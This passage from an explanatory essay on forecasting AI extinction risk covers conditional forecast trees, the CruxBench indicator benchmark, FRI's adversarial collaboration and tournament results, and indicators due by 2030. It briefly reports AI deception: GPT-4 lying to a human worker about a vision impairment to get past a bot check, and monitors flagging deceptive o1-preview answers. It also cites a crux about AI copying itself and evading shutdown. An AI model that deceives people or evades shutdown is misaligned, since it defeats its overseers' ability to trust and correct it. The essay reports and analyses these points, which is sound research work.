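Popular questions are also a weak baseline. People forecast chess matches because they find them interesting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms were not trying to maximise the value of information. The study did not include questions that someone had written quickly for the same purpose, for example by spending an afternoon listing possible signs of AI catastrophe. It gives decent evidence that popular questions are poor indicators of extinction risk, but without that comparison it gives only weak evidence that interviews are the best way to find good ones.

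The interviews produced ideas that the platforms lacked. McCaslin compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and judged that the questions fully or mostly covered only two. This was one person's judgment of her own project, but the gap was large.

### Four answers at once

Seven of the superforecasters then built a conditional tree from four of their top-scoring questions, on disempowerment, pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking. They worked through all 16 combinations of answers in early 2024. Two of them had become more worried by then, and the group's average forecast of extinction was now 0.94%.

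If all four questions resolved yes, the average forecast would rise by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%. If all four resolved no, it would fall to 0.3 times its current level, or about 0.3%. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that the pathogen and mass-death questions would both resolve yes, in which case the forecast would rise to 6.21%.

Multiplying the separate relative risks from the earlier survey gives a very different answer for four yeses:

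13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4 ≈ 1,400

This would raise a forecast from 0.25% to about 350%, which is impossible. Multiplying likelihood ratios instead, as if the indicators were independent, would still raise it to about 80%. When the superforecasters considered the four answers together, they forecast about 10%.

Overlap between the indicators is a natural explanation. An AI that had killed a million people would probably also have shown some power-seeking behaviour, so learning about both adds less than the separate ratings suggest. But the figures come from separate surveys, so they can only illustrate the point. The two kinds of average also give the most weight to different people. The person with the hundredfold update dominates the relative risk for disempowerment, while someone whose current forecast for extinction was 4.2% accounts for nearly two thirds of the average forecast in the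 tree.

### Can language models write the questions?

All this took a lot of work. The experts were willing to talk for an hour but were much less enthusiastic about rating questions afterwards. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to forecast four of the top indicators on Metaculus, along with the ultimate question and the links between them. They also suggested that language models could take over some of the work of finding and filtering questions.

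Language models can already write questions that resolve cleanly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave web-searching models 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as inspiration. The models drafted about 14,000 questions, and other models checked them for ambiguity and quality, leaving 1,499. From a hand-checked sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions had to be cancelled because they couldn't be resolved properly, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

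A clear question can still have no bearing on anything important. Bosse and colleagues did run one experiment that comes closer to question clusters. For 500 of the questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions, then researched and forecast each one before another model forecast the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 (on a scale from 0 to 1, not the 0 to 2 scale used earlier). But the subquestions had not yet resolved, and they came with extra research from two days later, so the gain may be due as much to the extra information as to the choice of subquestions.

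CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026, tests the choice of indicators more directly. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave eight language models up to ten news articles about each. Each model then proposed one indicator that should resolve within a window of at most 30 days. A separate model determined whether and when the indicator had resolved. The score was the KL divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment and in the 24 hours after. An indicator that could not be resolved scored zero.

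| | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Other five models | 0.009–0.012 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. The best model scored about twice as high as random timing and an eighth as high as the maximum possible with hindsight. No forecaster could reach that maximum, because some of the largest price movements come from noise or from events nobody could have foreseen.

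Small differences in wording had large effects on an indicator's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's indicator question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. When the authorities announced two arrests, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and the indicator scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests, so the indicator scored only 0.002 bits.

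The scoring method assumes that the indicator caused the price to move, which is often doubtful. Another market was on whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's indicator was whether the two sides would announce talks about restarting group activities, while Llama 3.3's was just whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. Both indicators resolved when news broke that the group was returning, so both scored 0.502 bits. Yet almost any statement by the members about their plans would have satisfied Llama 3.3's indicator, even an announcement that they were giving up.

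Also, about 64% of the indicators resolved no because nothing had happened by the deadline, which left no event to measure. The market may have been adjusting to this for weeks, and any movement on the last day may have a different cause. Averaging over 293 questions removes some of this noise but does not show which individual indicators were good.

Dai and colleagues therefore also checked whether the answers helped with forecasting. They gave three other models an indicator and its answer, and asked them to forecast the main question. With the indicators from Claude Opus 4.6, the Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This is better evidence that the indicators were informative, because it compares the forecasts with what happened.

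Researchers can't apply either test directly to extinction by 2100 because nobody can score that question in time. A market on extinction could also never pay the winners, so its price would be a poor guide to the risk. Researchers would have to go back to asking people how much the answer to each indicator question would change their forecasts.

The models in CruxBench are also no longer the newest. Its questions cover events from September 2025 onwards, and Dai and colleagues excluded models that might have learned the answers in training. Among the eight models they tested, scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so newer models would probably do better. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Bosse and colleagues compared questions written by models with questions from expert interviews. To compare them, forecasters could rate both kinds for the same ultimate question without knowing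 which were which.

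## Whether the indicators change forecasters' minds

A high value of information means only that forecasters expect an answer to change their minds. Researchers can test this only by waiting for the answer and then asking the forecasters again. Most of FRI's indicators have not yet resolved, but FRI has studied how people on both sides of the AI debate respond to arguments and to a few years of fast progress.

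### A disagreement that survived debate

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

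Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that participants had spent too little time on AI or that the experts did not know the best arguments for worrying about it. FRI therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. (A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.) In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

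FRI recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

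The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four.

The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react. The effect of the debate itself was therefore probably even smaller than the shifts in the medians.

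In a survey at the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason their views moved so little. Small movements are also common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, and about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

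### What the best cruxes could settle

Each group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table gives the median answers to this and other leading cruxes. The starting medians were 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Crux, due by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of a yes | Sceptics' forecast after a yes | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Concerned group's forecast after a yes |
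|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk forecasts | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |

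Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would follow their peers mainly because a change of mind among people they trust would indicate new information. Peer opinion is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show what the new information would be, so it does little to explain the disagreement.

The question about the evaluators' finding was the best crux for narrowing the gap. It resolves yes if METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project reaches that conclusion by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

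An invented pair of forecasters, with forecasts near their group medians, shows how this works. The concerned forecaster is at 25%, gives the finding a 25% chance, and would move to 30% if the finding came in. The sceptic is at 0.1%, gives it a 1% chance, and would move to 1%. The gap between them is 24.9 points now, and would be 29 after a yes and 23.2 after a no. With the compromise probability from the VOD calculation, here 5.5%, the expected gap is 23.6 points, again about 5% smaller. The gap narrows only after a no, which would slightly reassure the concerned forecaster.

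This pair can expect to converge only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If two coherent forecasters give an indicator the same probability, the answer cannot reduce their expected gap in percentage points, because neither expects their own forecast to move on average. Suppose, for example, that both give the theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, and that a yes would take the concerned forecaster from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptic at 0.1%. A yes would narrow the gap from 24.9 points to 1.9, but a no would widen it to 26.1, so the expected gap remains 24.9 points.

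An indicator can also fail to change forecasters' minds when they disagree about how likely it is. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%, but the median participant in each group would learn nothing about existential risk from the answer. The same was true of whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year.

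The gap between the groups was expected to close only slightly, which suggests that most of the dispute is about what happens after 2030, or about how to reason from the evidence. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

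The groups also started from different analogies. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would show which starting point is better.

The 5% figure is limited evidence, though. It applies to one question, and FRI did not ask how far several surprising answers together would move participants. It is also an average weighted by how likely participants thought each answer was, so a result they considered nearly impossible could move them much further.

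### What fast progress changed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. For AI, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
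| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone has a likelihood ratio of almost 4 in favour of the experts' view. But all four results reflect the same advance in language models, so they are not independent evidence.

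Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-range risks were all close to zero. The sceptics were more wrong about the speed of AI, but the tournament gives little reason to prefer either side's extinction forecast. It is also a fairly weak test, with only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects.

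Another FRI study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), examined how language models might affect the risk of epidemics. Most of the biosecurity experts in the study expected one warning sign, AI reaching a critical threshold, to appear no earlier than 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), it had already appeared in early 2025.

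The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), provides better evidence on changing minds. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In mid-2025 the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. FRI repeated the question in April and May 2026.

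The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without an organised debate.

About 74% of forecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. Large falls were nearly as common as large rises, so some of the movement is probably noise. The scale measures AI's importance, not its danger, so a forecaster could move from 7 to 9 and still think extinction very unlikely.

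The panel may still have expected too little progress from AI. It forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

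Forecasters also revise in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when well-known commentators expect AGI. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

### Three indicators due by 2030

None of these surveys tests whether particular indicators change forecasters' minds as much as the forecasters predicted. Three of the conditional-tree questions due by 2030 show how hard that will be to test. The chances and relative risks are averages from the 2023 survey by McCaslin and colleagues.

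| Indicator | Super­forecasters' chance of a yes | Super­forecasters' relative risk | Experts' chance of a yes | Experts' relative risk | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue | 33% | 2.5 | 17% | 1.2 | Open until 2030 unless growth falls short |
| Autonomous purchasing | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 | Not plainly met |
| Deceptive AI | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 | Met on a literal reading |

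The deep learning revenue question resolves yes only if at least one of four named market-research firms reports that revenue at least doubled over every two-year period between 2023 and 2030. That requires growth of about 41% a year. The leading AI developers' sales have grown much faster, but the answer depends on how the research firms define the deep learning market. The question could resolve no early if growth is too slow in any one period, but it can't resolve yes until the 2030 figures are available.

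**Autonomous purchasing.** Any one of three conditions is enough:

- an executive of a goods-producing, retail or wholesale company with at least $500 million in revenue says that AI autonomously performs at least 40% of its purchasing
- a representative survey of chief executives finds that AI completes an average of 10% of purchasing at S&P 500 companies without direct human involvement
- AI products designed to make complex, novel purchasing decisions autonomously reach $10 billion in revenue or a million users

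The third is probably the closest. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting people buy from some shops inside ChatGPT, which has far more than a million users. But the user still chose the product and confirmed the order, so this does not clearly count.

The **deceptive AI** question also has three alternative conditions. Two require an incident followed by an investigation or an expert judgment. The third requires only that a top lab publicly report "deceptive" behaviour, or something equivalent, by a state-of-the-art system it created. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that a monitor had flagged just under 1% of its o1-preview model's answers as deceptive. OpenAI had arguably satisfied the condition even before the survey, when it reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had told a human worker during a test that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

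A forecaster who read the third condition that literally should have given it a probability near 100% and predicted almost no update. The forecasters evidently had something more serious in mind. If they still counted the question as a yes, their average answers would imply that the superforecasters' probability would rise from 0.25% to about 0.8% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 18.5%. But a superforecaster could fairly say that this was not the event they had agreed to update on.

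McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, beginning in 2030, to see whether their new forecasts match the predicted ones.

### Can anyone rely on the predicted updates?

Every predicted update includes a forecast for 2100. The best evidence for forecasting so far ahead is still the 25-year study of slow-changing variables. Rosenberg and colleagues note that its experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than forecasts over two years or less. McCaslin and colleagues accept that conditional trees do not provide a useful signal if long-range forecasts are generally unreliable.

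CSET researchers go further and question whether a single probability is the right tool. They imagine a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. They argue that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and prefer methods that report both ends of the range. A range would better reflect how little forecasters know about extinction in 2100, and indicators could still help narrow it. But FRI's formulas for the value of information take a single number from each forecaster, so using ranges would require new formulas.

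McCaslin and colleagues say that their forecasters often gave incoherent conditional forecasts at first, and that there is little research on how to ask for such forecasts or how accurate they are.

Some answers also changed a lot between rounds. One question in the adversarial collaboration was about two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In the ten-minute round, the concerned group's median forecast if the answer turned out to be yes was 37%, well above its initial forecast. In the hour-long round, on a reworked version of the question, it was 17%, below the initial forecast. The exact size of an update can't mean very much if an hour's thought can reverse its direction.

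Researchers could test conditional forecasting on subjects where the answers come quickly. FRI has run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, which might show whether people can estimate conditional probabilities at all. Success there would be only modest evidence that they can do so for AI and extinction.

Forecasters may never make even a well-judged update, because people can find reasons to keep their old view once they know the answer. Tetlock's remedy is for rival camps to make reputational bets. Each side announces in advance which results would change its view and by how much, and loses credibility if it then refuses to update. FRI's participants recorded the necessary numbers, but Rosenberg and colleagues published those numbers under aliases, so the public can't hold anyone to them. Such a bet also needs better wording than the deception question, or the losing side can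 easily avoid conceding.

Even if participants changed their forecasts as they said they would, they would still disagree. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would still be about 25%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues more generally in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no development before advanced AI will serve as a fire alarm, because people will be able to explain away each one. He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. He cites experiments in which people alone in a room filling with smoke usually reported it, while people sitting with others who stayed calm usually did not.

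FRI's results partly support him. Both groups would watch their own peers for a signal, and hardly any event before 2030 was expected to bring them much closer. Better measurements may not help much either. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with FRI on how 8 experts and 10 superforecasters would interpret hypothetical AI results. It reports significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply.

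However, the expert panel did converge somewhat on AI's importance after nine months of progress, and the sceptics named events that would make them ten times more worried. Yudkowsky's argument is also about general agreement, which an early-warning system doesn't need, because a government that trusts its own forecasters can act on their updates before others agree.
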